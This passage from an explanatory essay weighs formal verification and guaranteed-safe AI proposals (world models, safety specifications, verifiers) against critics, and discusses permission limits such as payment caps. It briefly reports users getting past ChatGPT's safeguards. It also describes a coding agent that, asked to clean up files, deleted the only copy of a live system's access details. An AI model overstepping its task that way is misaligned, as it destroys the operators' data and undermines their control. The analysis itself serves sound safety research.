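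Exact methods avoid the overestimates by checking each combination of active and inactive units separately, but *n* units can have up to 2^*n* combinations. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned web page, gives the upper limit for such proofs as networks of about a million neurons, and only in special cases.

There are other obstacles besides size. Local robustness doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it doesn't cover a reworded email, because rewording isn't a small numerical change. And nobody has an exact statement to prove for most of what the firm wants from its assistant.

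In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a way to replace a trained network with code that can be proved correct. In what he calls a toy example, his group trained a small network to add numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. This worked because addition has an exact definition. The proof applies only to the code, so engineers would have to run the code instead of the network.

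Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to prove that the software running a language model calculates each next token exactly as the model's weights prescribe. Such a proof would rule out some faults, such as one customer's data reaching another customer. It wouldn't show whether the token is part of an honest answer or of a payment to a fraudster.

### Proofs about effects in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to the effects an AI system has outside the computer, using three components. A world model describes mathematically what would happen after each possible output of the AI. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Engineers don't need to understand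 how the AI works internally, because the verifier can check its outputs alone.

They mainly argue that tests can't give enough confidence when a failure would be catastrophic. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways past its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with better theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

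The world model has to account for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. Suppose the firm has 30,000 euros, owes 20,000 in wages on Friday, and expects 15,000 from customers before then. If the model includes the possibility that every customer pays late, the verifier will let the assistant spend at most 10,000 before Friday. The wages are then safe whatever the customers do, as long as nothing else takes money from the account. But the assistant must delay a 12,000-euro invoice that the firm could probably have afforded.

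The world model may also be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps and only 37% over 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the engineers would need to know that the model is wrong no more than about once in 100,000 steps.

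Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody has world models good enough for the dangers that matter most. Proofs apply to symbols, and someone has to establish separately that the symbols match the world. For example, engineers verified that the landing software for NASA's Perseverance rover was free of certain internal faults. This was useful, but it didn't prove anything about whether the spacecraft would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

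Living things are much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that the biological models needed for such proofs are far beyond current science. Dickson adds that even a valid proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine is built as the proof assumes.

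Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers testing, which assumes that future use will resemble the tests, though the beliefs in a world model can still be false.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. But it wouldn't show that people could check such models, because the AI's knowledge might be spread through billions of weights, where nobody could inspect it. That knowledge might also be accurate only about the parts of the world that the plan involves.

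A reader replying to Dickson objected that he had made the proposals sound harder than they are. Proponents also want to prove narrower claims, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. These claims concern a small part of the world that people have built to follow rules. The firm's bank balance is more like the login system than like a virus, so it is realistic to guarantee something about payments but not about the harm a chatbot's advice might do.

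Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help write proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon help model the world. The work on software libraries fits both expectations, since its proofs rely on a model of a processor, which people designed and can describe exactly.

### What limits cost and what they miss

Every limit blocks some useful work. If the assistant handles 100 payments a day and an employee spends two minutes approving each one, approvals take more than three hours. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests stop reading them. An employee would still approve every payment, but the approvals would offer little protection. Competition also makes strict limits hard to maintain. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but thinks that a developer who offered only that, instead of generally capable AI, would lose out to competitors.

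Other harms come from actions that the limits allow. An assistant that may send email can promise a customer a discount that the firm can't afford. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an example from research on coding agents in which an agent asked to clean up files deleted the only copy of the access details for a live system. A ban on deleting files would have made the job impossible, but the engineers could have limited the damage by keeping every deleted file for a month, without having to guess which file the agent would delete by mistake. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination, as in Spera's proof about two agents.

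Engineers can also set the limit wrongly, as happened with the open internet connection in the hacking tests. To catch such a mistake, they can send the payment service a harmless unapproved request, see whether the service rejects it, and repeat the check whenever someone changes the settings.

Choosing a sensible limit still takes some prediction, in this case of ordinary spending. If the firm has rarely paid out more than 1,800 euros in a day, a daily cap of 2,000 will seldom delay ordinary payments, while a cap of 20,000 would allow losses ten times as large. If the forecast is too low, the firm will pay some bills late, but the cap will still limit its losses.
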